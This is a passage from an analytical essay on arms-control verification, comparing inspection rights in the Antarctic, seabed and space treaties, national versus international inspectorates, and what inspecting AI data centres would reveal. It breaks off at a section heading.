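Satellites can photograph a ship that is laying something, but they are little help below the surface because light penetrates even clear seawater only to a limited depth. National technical means on the ocean floor are mainly sonar, cameras and small submarines. In 1971, only a few countries had equipment that could work in deep water, and the United States had the most.

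Even the United States has struggled to find a single object on the seabed. In January 1966, two American military aircraft collided over Spain, and a hydrogen bomb fell into the Mediterranean. A fisherman had seen it come down, an advantage that a government looking for a hidden weapon would not have. The US Navy still needed about 80 days, many ships and the research submarine Alvin to find the bomb and raise it from about 870 metres.

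At the 1977 review conference, the Dutch delegate said that his country, and presumably most of the others present, could not detect a violation and depended on the great powers for information. The right to ask another party for help did not solve this problem, because the states best able to help were also the most likely suspects.

Many more governments can search the seabed today because they can hire the equipment. After Argentina lost its submarine San Juan in 2017, it eventually hired a private company, Ocean Infinity, whose robotic vehicles found the wreck at a depth of about 900 metres a year after the loss. Companies also survey the seabed for oil fields, cables and wind farms, so they may come across a suspicious object by chance.

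Searching the seabed without a lead is still impractical. A robotic vehicle that moves at 2 metres a second and scans a strip 400 metres wide covers about 69 square kilometres a day. It could search a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres in less than five days, but it would need more than 14,000 years to cover the world's ocean floor, which is roughly 360 million square kilometres.

Maps of the ocean floor are too incomplete and too coarse to solve the problem. By mid-2025, an international project called Seabed 2030 had gathered modern depth measurements for about 27 per cent of it. Each point on the project's map represents an area at least 100 metres across, so a 12-metre cylinder would not show up. The maps might help a government work out where someone could place a weapon, but it would need other intelligence to know where to send a vehicle.

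### What the review conferences found

The 1977 conference noted "with satisfaction" that no party had found it necessary to use the complaint and verification procedures in Article III. The Soviet delegate knew of no case that had raised doubts, and the American delegate had no evidence of a violation. But a state can simply observe without telling anyone, so the conference could not know how often states had done so.

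Delegates disagreed about what the lack of complaints meant. According to FAS, the conference concluded that the treaty's first five years had shown its effectiveness. But the American delegate, Sloss, acknowledged that nobody had tested the verification procedure. Romania pointed out that the treaty provided no way for states to share information about new deep-sea technology, which made it hard to reach firm conclusions about compliance.

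Japan proposed a group of experts to establish the facts of a dispute before it reached the Security Council. The United States was not convinced that changes would be useful, and the conference did not create a permanent group. It agreed only that parties could already set up temporary ones.

Two more conferences, in 1983 and 1989, again judged the treaty effective. In 1992, governments at the Conference on Disarmament decided informally that a fourth conference was unnecessary, according to NTI's *Seabed Treaty* page. There has been no public report of a state using the formal procedures since then.

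States have probably complied with the ban, but mostly for reasons other than Article III. Purver (2016), in *Canada and the Control of Arms on the Seabed*, calls the treaty a preventative "non-armament" measure because it covered weapons that were technically feasible but that no one had yet placed on the seabed. Governments had little reason to put them there, since submarines could already carry nuclear missiles and were harder to find than anything fixed to the bottom.

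Canada had done much to shape Article III, but its delegate told the 1977 conference that states were unlikely ever to test the verification procedure, and that it should not be a precedent for agreements of a different kind.

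## Does it matter whether inspectors work for a state or for an international body?

Whether inspectors work for a state or an international body mainly affects how many places they reach and who can rely on their findings. National observers, like those in Antarctica, answer to the state that chose them, while an international inspectorate is a permanent body whose inspectors answer jointly to a treaty's members. An inspectorate can visit many more sites and give small states findings they could not get for themselves. But it depends on its members for money, and often for information about where to look.

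### An early comparison

*Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1966), an article by James Simsarian in the American Journal of International Law, compared two inspection systems that had recently begun work. In Antarctica, national teams checked that nobody was using the continent for military purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sent its own teams to check that nuclear materials and facilities were not being used for military purposes.

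Both systems were still limited. Only the twelve original signatories could inspect in Antarctica, because the three states that had joined since did not do enough research there. *On-Site Inspections* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that the IAEA at first inspected only what agreements between two countries had placed under its safeguards.

Governments drafting new nuclear treaties were already turning to the IAEA, though. Simsarian cites two drafts from 1965, one for a nuclear-free Latin America and a US one for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both provided for IAEA inspection, although the US draft also allowed an equivalent system. An international inspectorate suited such treaties because many future members would have few nuclear specialists to send abroad as inspectors.

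According to a 2026 white paper from Kobe University, the Antarctic clause paved the way for the inspection systems of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. If it did, the two systems still differed: the missile treaty used national inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention created an international inspectorate.

### Who inspects under other arms control treaties?

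The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days analysing it at an online event on arms control and AI, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. Two teams looked at who does the inspecting. They found 99 mechanisms, or separate arrangements for checking compliance, in agreements from 1959 to 2015. A single treaty can contain several.

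Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, sort inspection mechanisms into three types. States may inspect each other, as in Antarctica; create a new organisation to do it, as they did under the Chemical Weapons Convention; or delegate the job to an existing organisation, such as the IAEA.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that states inspect each other in 95 per cent of bilateral mechanisms and 53 per cent of multilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that institutions inspect in 4.9 per cent of bilateral mechanisms and 47.4 per cent of multilateral ones. The two sets of percentages look different but fit the same counts:

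| | States inspect each other | An institution inspects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral mechanisms | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral mechanisms | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All mechanisms | 78 | 21 | 99 |

Of the 18 multilateral mechanisms run by institutions, 10 use a body that the treaty created and 8 use an outside one.

Chennery and colleagues give the number of agreements as 31, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* notes that an update in June 2025 added agreements to the database, so the teams may have used different versions. That would be surprising, since both found exactly 99 mechanisms. The discrepancy does not affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms.

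The contrast between bilateral and multilateral treaties comes mostly from the number of inspecting relationships to manage. Two states that inspect each other have two. If all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention inspected each other, there would be 37,056 (193 × 192). The Antarctic Treaty avoids this problem because only 29 states may inspect and most of them seldom do.

Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions are responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspection, which a state demands when it suspects a breach. Challenge inspections account for 9 of the 21 institutional mechanisms, but only 4 of the 78 in which states inspect each other. The researchers conclude that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries.

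The sample is too small for that conclusion. If the coders had classified three of the nine the other way, institutions would have had fewer than half. Mechanisms in the same treaty are also not independent, because the same negotiators wrote them, so the effective sample is closer to 31 treaties than to 99 cases. The choice of label may also explain part of the result. An Antarctic observer can visit a station because it looks suspicious, but the visit does not count as a challenge because the observer's government need not give a reason.

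The database also records only what treaties provide for, so a procedure that nobody has ever used counts as much as one that inspectors use every week.

### Thirty Americans outside a Russian factory

National inspectors can be far more intrusive than the Antarctic ones. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. They checked every truck that left to make sure none carried the SS-20, a missile the treaty banned. They had to watch constantly because the factory still made a legal long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled the SS-20's. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. The right to these inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to Future Policy's *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015).

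Thirty people working all year provide almost 11,000 inspector-days. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, used 7,544 inspector-days in 2017 to cover 291 sites in 53 countries, excluding its work on Syria (OPCW 2018). Two superpowers could each afford to keep thirty people watching one factory all year, but few other governments could.

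*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), also from the Uppsala event, scored treaties from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. The 1987 missile treaty scored 53.74 and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69. Both relied on national inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35 and the Seabed Treaty 13.82.

The team chose the weights itself and gave a treaty credit for having many mechanisms, which lowers the score of the Antarctic Treaty because it grants sweeping access in a few lines. Even so, the high scores of the two American-Soviet treaties show that strict inspection does not require an international body, though it does seem to require that both sides want it and can carry it out.

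### Money and skill

Where many states are involved, an international inspectorate can carry out far more inspections than individual states can. The OPCW carried out 321 inspections or rotations of inspectors in 2017, nearly as many as the 335 station inspections that Conde Garrido counted in Antarctica over 62 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. They also found that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. A permanent body can maintain such equipment for decades, whereas Antarctic inspection teams leave after a few weeks.

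The drawback is that one large contributor can disrupt everyone's inspections by not paying. The OPCW was short about a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, and by October 2026 the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for the year. These figures come from Al-Ahed News' *Iran's Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2026), which attributes them to Reuters. Al-Ahed is a Lebanese outlet aligned with Hezbollah and hostile to Washington, but a more sympathetic source, Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, also reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned members that the organisation might have to cut core activities.

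In Antarctica, if one government stops paying for its inspections, the others can continue theirs. But nobody has to make up for the lost inspections, and several years can pass with hardly any.

A permanent inspectorate can also train specialists. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes courses in handling live chemical agents, interviewing witnesses and running a mobile laboratory. Antarctic teams come together for one trip, and their skills depend on who is available. A member of the 2012 American and Russian Antarctic team wrote for the US Naval Academy's alumni association that only one of the four Americans had military experience.

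The OPCW has weakened this advantage by limiting inspectors to seven years of service, which makes it hard to keep rare skills. In November 2024 its members let it rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW reports that this has noticeably helped.

### Independence and equal treatment

A national observer is openly partial. FAS notes that every American inspection in Antarctica up to 1989 included Soviet facilities. This was a sensible use of limited time, since the United States worried most about the Soviet Union, but it made Soviet stations more likely than British ones to be inspected by Americans. An international inspectorate can set a schedule for all states, and its findings are harder for a state to dismiss as enemy propaganda.

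Yet international inspectors depend on states for more than money. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the IAEA relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites. Those agencies choose what to pass on, and are unlikely to report an ally as readily as a rival. The IAEA must then decide whether a tip is good enough to act on. This is still a useful check, and one that a government sending its own observers to Antarctica does not face.

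The IAEA must also promote nuclear energy under its statute, and Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides critical of the agency, argues that this has reinforced low expectations of what its inspectors will find. Even-handed inspectors can also work under an unequal treaty. The five states that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect, while other members must open all their nuclear material to inspection.

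Governments also argue over who gets these jobs. At a meeting in late 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister told Dallafior that the secretariat must be impartial and asked her to help qualified Iranians get posts in it, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran world's biggest victim of chemical weapons*.

### Can international inspectors keep secrets?

A host knows that a national observer's job is to report everything of interest to a foreign government. An international inspector has a duty of confidentiality, which should make the host more willing to grant access. But the inspector is still a citizen of some country and may return to work there. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which gave other hosts good reason to be wary of international inspectors.

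Limits on what inspectors may see protect a host's secrets better than the choice of who employs them. At Votkinsk, the Americans monitored the factory's exits but did not tour its workshops. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while the host keeps unrelated secrets hidden. For example, a host may cover machines, log off computers or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. The Antarctic Treaty has no such rules, but they have been less necessary there because a polar station usually has fewer secrets than a chemical plant.

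### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the suspected state may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. The suspected state may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, and can use managed access once they are there.

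According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, and there is no public sign of a request since. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, but it called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

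States have had plenty of occasions to request a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack at Douma in Syria in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Galvis (2025), in *For the Sake of All Mankind*, a Princeton student thesis, attributes the procedure's long disuse to a belief that it is too drastic, complicated and polarising. She also argues that governments have turned to small-scale chemical attacks partly because they do not expect a challenge. That is plausible, but these governments may expect to escape serious punishment whatever inspectors find.

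When an inspection right goes unused, states also become less ready for inspectors. The OPCW reported in 2025 that 51 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors and that 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use. A state could therefore lose days to paperwork after a request for an inspection.

In practice, members have asked the OPCW for missions less confrontational than challenge inspections, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. These missions have led to accusations, which challenge inspections never have. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reports that OPCW investigations found that Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Russia protected Syria, so this is good evidence that an international body can accuse a state with a powerful ally. In Antarctica, by contrast, Tamm found that national inspectors rarely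 name a breach, even of environmental rules.

But the OPCW could not make Syria reveal everything. It verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, yet its inspectors confirmed only in May 2026 that more munitions had survived, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026). The inspectors still worked for the OPCW, but by then President Assad had fallen and a new government was cooperating. OPCW (2026) reported that its teams had visited 20 locations since March 2025 and that the authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

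The main obstacle to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is that a government must first accuse another. Governments can send observers to inspect Antarctic stations without accusing anyone, which helps explain why they regularly use that right but not the right to request a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on this experience when they propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger inspections under an AI treaty.

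### The inspectors that the Consultative Meeting could appoint

Antarctica could have both state and international inspectors, because Article 14(2)(b) of the Madrid Protocol lets the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting designate its own observers. France told the Meeting's 2016–17 review that this unused option could help the parties identify "the right targets" and motivate them to take part. The review recommended discussing the idea.

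Britain and Norway were more cautious. According to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, they said that each party should decide for itself whether to join an inspection programme. They were discussing joint inspections, but their comments suggest how they might respond to a team that the Meeting controlled.

The fisheries convention for the Southern Ocean combines national and international control of observers. Member states designate them under Article XXIV, although Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy* describes them as appointees of the convention's commission. The observers work under terms that the commission sets and report their findings to it. The Consultative Meeting could similarly borrow national experts for a season and give them common instructions, without employing anyone permanently.

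A standing inspectorate in Antarctica could inspect the facilities that no one has inspected yet, return to check whether promises had been kept, and apply the same standards at every station. Parties without ships could rely on its reports. It would also spare a small country from having to criticise a neighbour whose runway it uses.

Yet the Meeting decides by consensus, so a state that feared inspection could block the inspection procedures, the appointments or the budget. The OPCW can avoid such a veto by voting. In 2018 its members voted, over Russia's objection, to have it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Antarctic inspectors would also need ships and aircraft, which only governments with polar programmes could readily lend them. Some claimants might still fear that an international inspectorate would be a step towards international administration.

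The Meeting's observers would also have a narrower job than national ones. Article 14 concerns compliance with the environmental protocol, so it would not clearly authorise them to investigate a military antenna. A state worried about the antenna would still have to send its own observers under Article VII, and the protocol does not prevent it from doing so.

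## Why did states accept in empty places what they refused at home?

States accepted inspection in empty places mainly because inspectors would learn little of military use there, whereas at home they might see secrets unrelated to the treaty. A lack of people does not explain it, since the right of access is much weaker on the ocean floor, where nobody lives, than in Antarctica, where scientists work all year.

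### Three inspections or seven?

The Soviet Union had agreed to let inspectors into its Antarctic stations at any time. But in talks with the United States and Britain on a ban on all nuclear tests, it spent the next few years bargaining over a handful of visits to its own territory. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

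In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in response to an American suggestion of 20, according to a chronology in Time. It withdrew the proposal in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three.

Khrushchev seems to have believed that the Americans would accept about as few inspections as he was offering. Kennedy wrote to him that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned only a figure between eight and ten. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the US ambassador in Moscow had instructions in April 1963 to deny, if asked, that his government had ever meant to suggest two to four. That month the Western powers reportedly offered about 30 inspections over seven years,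 or just over four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. American officials argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons, but *The Harvard Crimson* reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted.

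The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. According to ADST (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, Khrushchev signalled in July that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and the three governments signed one 21 days after their talks opened in Moscow. Underground tests were the only kind that required inspectors on the ground, so the ban needed none. Five months after the signing, American inspectors toured the Soviet Antarctic stations at Vostok and Mirny.

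Kennedy told Khrushchev that he was not sure he fully understood why Moscow found inspections so difficult. Two political scientists have since offered a general explanation.

### How much access is too much?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states pay for arms races that an agreement could spare them. Fear of cheating may be one reason, and a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect wherever it liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such access because inspectors see more than they came to check. Someone looking for banned missiles at a base also learns where its defences are and how to attack it.

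An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspectors need enough access to make cheating likely to fail. But they must not learn so much that their own government would do better to abandon the agreement and attack, or to start an arms race with its new knowledge. Put as a condition:

**least access that verifies ≤ most access that security allows**

The minimum rises when cheating would bring a large advantage, when a state could do it quickly, or when the forbidden activity looks like a legal one. The maximum falls when a state keeps other secrets in the same place. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both would gain from one.

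A state can sometimes verify an agreement without access. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. Governments failed to limit armies and air forces in the same period. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that they would reveal how weak its defences were, and its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". A state may therefore want to hide that it has too few weapons.

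The same conflict can make an innocent state look guilty. In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq needed to see presidential palaces and the offices of a security service that had kept weapons programmes hidden. That service also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing these visits, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

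American analysts saw a similar motive in Moscow in 1963. They thought Soviet leaders mainly feared that inspectors would help the United States find targets. The analysts also noted that the leaders objected in principle to any authority on Soviet soil outside their control.

### An Antarctic station and a missile base

A simplified version of the condition, with invented numbers, shows how it can allow inspection at one site and rule it out at another. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a state that cheats, which rises with the access they have. Suppose the agreement is worth 40 points to each side. A state that cheats gains *G* points if it escapes detection and loses the 40 if it is caught. Cheating brings no expected gain if (1 − *d*)*G* ≤ 40*d*, that is, if *d* is at least *G* ÷ (*G* + 40).

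Suppose that enough access to make detection certain would also give the inspecting state a military advantage worth *S* points, and that less access would give it a proportional share, *dS*. The inspecting state will keep the agreement only if *dS* is at most 40, so *d* can be at most 40 ÷ *S*.

| | Antarctic station | Missile base | Missile base with a sensor at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from undetected cheating (*G*) | 10 | 60 | 60 |
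| Value of the secrets exposed (*S*) | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Least access that verifies | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Most access that security allows | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Is an agreement possible? | Yes | No | Yes |

The state has little to gain by cheating at the station, and inspectors there would learn almost nothing beyond whether it is complying, so any level of access from 20 per cent up would work. At the missile base, inspectors would need 60 per cent access to verify the agreement, but the state can allow only 40 per cent without compromising its security.

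The last column resembles the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept them at their own sites either. Negotiators then limited continuous monitoring to one factory on each side. The Americans also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but each government judged that it would learn enough and reveal little.

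The Antarctic record suggests that states had very little temptation to cheat there. If inspectors had only about a 13 per cent chance of catching a two-year breach at an average station, then by the formula, inspection alone would deter a state only when its gain from cheating was less than about 15 per cent of the agreement's value to it. States apparently complied more because a secret base on the ice was of little use to them than because they feared inspectors.

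The calculation is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which two states bargain over many rounds. It also assumes that secrets leak in proportion to access, though a first look inside a secret base might reveal most of what matters.

A deeper problem is that nobody can measure the minimum precisely. Washington's figure fell from 20 inspections a year to seven in less than three years. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, explains that opponents of a test ban could push the figure up by stressing that a state might set off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it. This was physically possible, but whether a state could do it in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

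This makes Coe and Vaynman's theory hard to refute. Whenever talks fail, someone can say afterwards that the minimum must have exceeded the maximum. The theory is most convincing where documents from the time show officials worrying about particular secrets, as British ministers did in the 1930s.

### Which technologies are easiest to inspect?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by two properties to explain why the conflict is worse for some than for others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many other secrets a close look would expose.

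| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: warships |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | States accept close inspection of a narrow activity: nuclear material | Agreements usually fail: cyber weapons, drones |

Space technology moved from the easiest group to the hardest. In the 1960s satellites had only a few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet satellite was for. A 1966 report concluded that it would be "extremely difficult" to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. US officials therefore felt they could rely on their own intelligence to check compliance with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on such weapons.

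By the late 1970s orbit was still almost empty of people, but new technology had made verification much harder. Armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The two superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose information that would create "an unacceptable risk".

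The Outer Space Treaty gives states the right to visit stations on the Moon but not in orbit. Vaynman and Volpe overlook this right when they write that the treaty had no verification provisions, which is true only of orbit. The omission obscures a useful comparison, because the same negotiators treated the two places differently.

They classify technologies rather than places, but their reasoning also helps explain the other two treaties. In Antarctica, inspectors could easily tell a missile silo from a laboratory, and there were few other military secrets nearby. On the seabed, nuclear weapons were harder to recognise, and inspectors searching for them might come across secret naval equipment.

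### Were there simpler reasons?

Of the places the three treaties cover, Antarctica has the strongest right of access, even though seven states claim parts of it. There is no right of access in orbit, which nobody owns. This counts against a simpler explanation, that states accepted inspectors because nobody owned these places and so no one's sovereignty was offended.

States have also accepted inspectors on their own soil where few military secrets were at risk. West Germany and many others agreed to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe report that in 1967 West German officials worried about industrial espionage but did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Some states agreed under pressure from the superpowers, but sovereignty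 did not prevent inspection. The frozen claims in Antarctica removed a legal objection to inspectors, but they do not explain why states were willing to reveal what was inside their stations.

The small number of places to inspect may also have mattered. It kept inspections affordable, but the Soviet Union was refusing only a few visits at home too. In 1963 Washington wanted seven a year, only slightly more than the average of 5.4 station inspections a year in Antarctica since 1961.

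Friendly contact between scientists explains the Antarctic clause better than it explains the Moon and seabed clauses. Soviet and American researchers were already working together in Antarctica before the treaty, whereas nobody was visiting anyone else's station on the Moon or the seabed. But the International Geophysical Year, which encouraged this cooperation, also included the first satellites, and it did not lead to a right to inspect them. The contact and the inspections may also have been possible for the same reason, since a government is more willing to let foreign scientists into a weather station than into a missile base.

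The United States also hoped that inspection in Antarctica would set a precedent. ADST reports that in the test-ban talks, the Western powers feared a weakly verified treaty might set a bad precedent for later ones. The hope of a precedent helps explain why Washington asked for access in Antarctica, but not why Moscow granted it. Soviet leaders would have had a reason to reject the Antarctic clause if they had expected it to make inspections at home harder to refuse. Nor does that hope explain why the United States opposed access to seabed installations ten years later.

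If the Antarctic clause was a precedent, it took a long time to have an effect. The Soviet Union accepted regular American inspections of missile sites on its own territory only in the 1987 treaty, 28 years after it signed the Antarctic one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. This is good evidence that inspection can expand step by step within one field, but it doesn't show that polar inspections led to missile inspections.

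### Where military equipment was close by

The differences between the treaties are the best evidence that secrets mattered more than people.

| Place and date | People | Military secrets nearby | Access that states agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 | Staff of research stations | Very few | Any station, at any time |
| Soviet territory, 1963 | A large population | Missile bases and other targets | None |
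| The Moon, 1967 | None | None yet | Visits after notice |
| Orbit, 1967 | Occasional crews | Spy satellites | None |
| The seabed, 1971 | None | Microphones that tracked submarines | Observation; inspection of a known owner's installation only by agreement |

States gave inspectors the most freedom in Antarctica, the treaty area where the most people worked, and much less where inspectors might have come near military equipment. The seabed had fewer people than Antarctica but weaker inspection rights, so a lack of people does not explain why states accepted access.

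Soviet secrecy, the usual explanation for failed inspection talks during the Cold War, cannot explain why the United States refused on the seabed the kind of inspection it had accepted on the Moon.

The Soviet proposal to open every seabed installation is weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union may have expected the United States to refuse. The American "anytime anywhere" proposal shows that a government can ask for access it would not grant to others, so the terms states finally accept are a better guide to their interests than their opening offers.

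The Moon is harder to explain with Coe and Vaynman's theory. Nobody had any secrets there in 1966, yet the Soviet Union refused to let other states visit whenever they chose. It may have been thinking of the stations and spacecraft it hoped to send. In a 1962 estimate that Vaynman and Volpe quote, American intelligence found that the Soviet space programme and the military used the same rockets and launch sites. But a visitor to the Moon would have seen the lander, not the rocket that launched it, so this overlap can explain only part of the refusal.

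Orbit fits the theory, but in two ways that are hard to separate. The United States had little need to inspect Soviet satellites, since it could usually work out what they were for, and both governments had good reason to keep foreigners away from their spy satellites. Either reason could have been enough to leave orbit out of the inspection clause.

### Why three treaties are too few

Three treaties cannot show which of these explanations mattered most, because Antarctica had nearly every advantage at once: few secrets, few sites, frozen territorial claims and scientists who already knew one another. Separating these causes would require cases that differed in only one respect, such as an Antarctic station beside a secret submarine base, and the three treaties offer no such case.

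The treaties are not independent cases either, because the same two governments dominated all three negotiations and drafters borrowed wording from one treaty for the next. Other things also changed between 1959 and 1971. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can itself bring rivals to an agreement and affect how strictly they monitor it. Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, after the Antarctic negotiations and before the lunar ones, so this change might explain some of the difference between the two clauses.

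All three treaties also banned weapons that governments had little wish to put in those places. The treaties are therefore poor evidence of how much access states would accept where cheating could bring a large advantage. The 1987 missile treaty is better evidence, because it removed weapons that both sides had already deployed.

The evidence about Soviet motives is also thin. Coe and Vaynman note that internal Soviet discussions are less readily available than American ones. Historians therefore rely heavily on public Soviet statements and American officials' guesses to explain why Moscow opened Mirny but not its own territory.

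## Why would the same access cost more at an AI laboratory or data centre?

Inspectors could walk through an AI data centre without much harm to its owner, but they would learn little about what its chips were doing. To find out, they would have to examine records, code and perhaps the AI models themselves, which are the owner's most valuable secrets, whereas Antarctic stations hold few secrets of that kind.

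### From the fence to the server hall

A large AI data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised chips, usually with an electrical substation nearby. From outside, inspectors could estimate the site's power needs from its cooling equipment, and so roughly how many chips it holds. The owner would lose almost nothing, since commercial satellites photograph the same equipment.

In the server hall, inspectors could count the chips, identify their type and trace the cables between them. The cables matter because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results. Fast connections throughout a hall suggest that the owner could train such a model there, but not that it has done so.

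*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that this part of a visit would be fairly safe. Inspectors using only their own senses would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because the layout, hardware and connections are what they came to check. That is reassuring for most commercial sites. But a precise plan of the hall would help a saboteur, and Harack and colleagues accept that armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want rivals to know where all those chips are.

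Counting every chip would also be slow, so inspectors would have to check samples. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. At one minute per chip, counting them once would take about 42,000 eight-hour days, more than five times the inspector-days that the OPCW used outside Syria in 2017.

### Logs, code and weights

Inspectors could start with the job log to find out what the chips had been computing. It records which program ran, when, on how many chips and for whom. If the log were complete and accurate, they could check whether any training run had exceeded a treaty's limit. They would also learn who the site's customers were and what its researchers were trying to build.

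Because the owner could falsify the log, inspectors would want to test it. One method, described by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to repeat part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and see whether the result matches. This requires the program and data the firm used. They think such checks could be quite invasive, and security cameras much less so.

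Training code shows how a firm turns data into a model, including any shortcuts its rivals haven't found. Anyone who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, has the model. Inspectors could test what a model can do by questioning it, without seeing the weights. But the owner could give them a less capable model to question, so they would need some way of checking the weights to rule that out.

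The same machines may also hold customers' data, such as company documents or questions about an illness. Little of this data would be relevant to a treaty, and the machines' owner has usually promised to keep it private.

In the laboratory, where researchers design new models, inspectors could learn as much from talking to staff as from examining the computers. A scientist might explain in a few minutes why a training run failed, which could settle an inspector's doubts but also save a competitor months of work if the inspector passed it on. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that people notice things around them and can recall them later. Both sides can examine software to make sure it doesn't collect and keep information this way, which they can't do with an inspector's memory.

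Military work would make every step more sensitive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verifying government and military data centres could matter even more than verifying commercial ones. If so, states would be least willing to admit inspectors to the sites where access mattered most. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in arms control generally. Even if a classified data centre had no AI chips, its government could hardly prove this without letting someone look inside.

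### Why the owner could not take a secret back

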